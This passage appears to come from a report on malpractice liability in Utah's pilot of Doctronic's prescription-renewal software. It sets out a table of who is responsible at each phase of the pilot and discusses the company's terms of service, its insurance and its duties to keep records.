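Utah's waiver concerns professional discipline, and a patient who is harmed can still sue. It is uncertain whom a court would hold responsible. "The courts have not worked that out," Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, mostly because no one has brought such a case yet. The table shows who would most naturally be responsible, given who does what.

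| Tier | Who makes the decision | Who is most exposed if it harms the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | A physician approves the software's recommendation | The physician, and Doctronic for a faulty recommendation |
| Phase 2 | The software, with a physician reviewing afterwards | Doctronic, and the physician if she let an error stand |
| Phase 3, outside the sample | The software | Doctronic |
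| Any phase, after a referral | A physician, using what the software collected | Whichever caused the error |

The last row applies Bitterman and colleagues' rule for shared control. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner tells the software about an operation next week. The software refers the case to a physician but leaves the operation out of its summary, and the physician renews the drug. If the physician had only the summary, the software caused the error. If the full conversation was on her screen, she may share the blame, and a court might ask how much time the company gave her to read it.

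The state will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals in the later phases, but the contract doesn't protect her from a lawsuit. A patient would see her name on the prescription and might reasonably assume that she had made the decision.

Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memo proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for claims about renewals, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The changes to the pilot listed in the state's later slides include updated terms that clarify liability. Doctronic says it also has malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

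A patient who sued would still have to prove what went wrong. Doctronic must log every decision point and keep the log available for review. But the contract exempts its software from the usual telehealth duty to create medical records and make them available to the patient, so the state may have easier access to the evidence than the patient does.
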